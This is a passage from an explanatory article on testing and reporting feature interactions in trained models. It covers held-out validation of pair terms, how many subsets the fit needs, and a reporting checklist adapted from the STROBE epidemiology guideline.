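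Adding a pair term always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the features don't interact, so prediction on held-out data is a better test. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came just from having more coefficients. They replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, and the pair terms predicted better in all 18 settings.

The test needs enough data to fit the pair model, which has 137 coefficients. The model improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings when fitted to 160 subsets, but in all 18 when fitted to 224 or more.

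The size of the residual takes more subsets to stabilize than the ranking does. If the unexplained part behaves like random noise, fitting k coefficients to n observations multiplies the held-out error by about 1 + k/(n − k − 1). For the pair model, this factor is 7.2 with 160 subsets and 2.2 with 256. The reported residual fell by nearly the same ratio, from 0.031 to 0.009, so the true value is probably closer to 0.004. Pairs may therefore explain more of the missing variation than reported.

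Ma and colleagues fitted a separate approximation for each prompt in the 18 settings. They used held-out subsets to test whether the interactions help predict other combinations on the same prompt. Testing whether a particular pair interacts in general would require held-out prompts.

### What to report

The epidemiology guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recommends giving the separate and joint effects of two exposures, so that readers can evaluate different types of interaction. The same practice suits trained models. A report of an interaction should state:

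- the features, the layer and token position, and the output score with its scale;
- all four outputs, so that readers can recalculate the contrast on another scale;
- the value that replaced each feature, and whether the intervention was at full strength;
- the prompts and templates, and how often the other features were kept;
- the spread and signs of the contrasts alongside any average, and the total variance alongside any share;
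- how many pairs the researchers tested and how they chose them;
- an interval over prompts or templates, and how much the interaction term improves prediction on held-out data.
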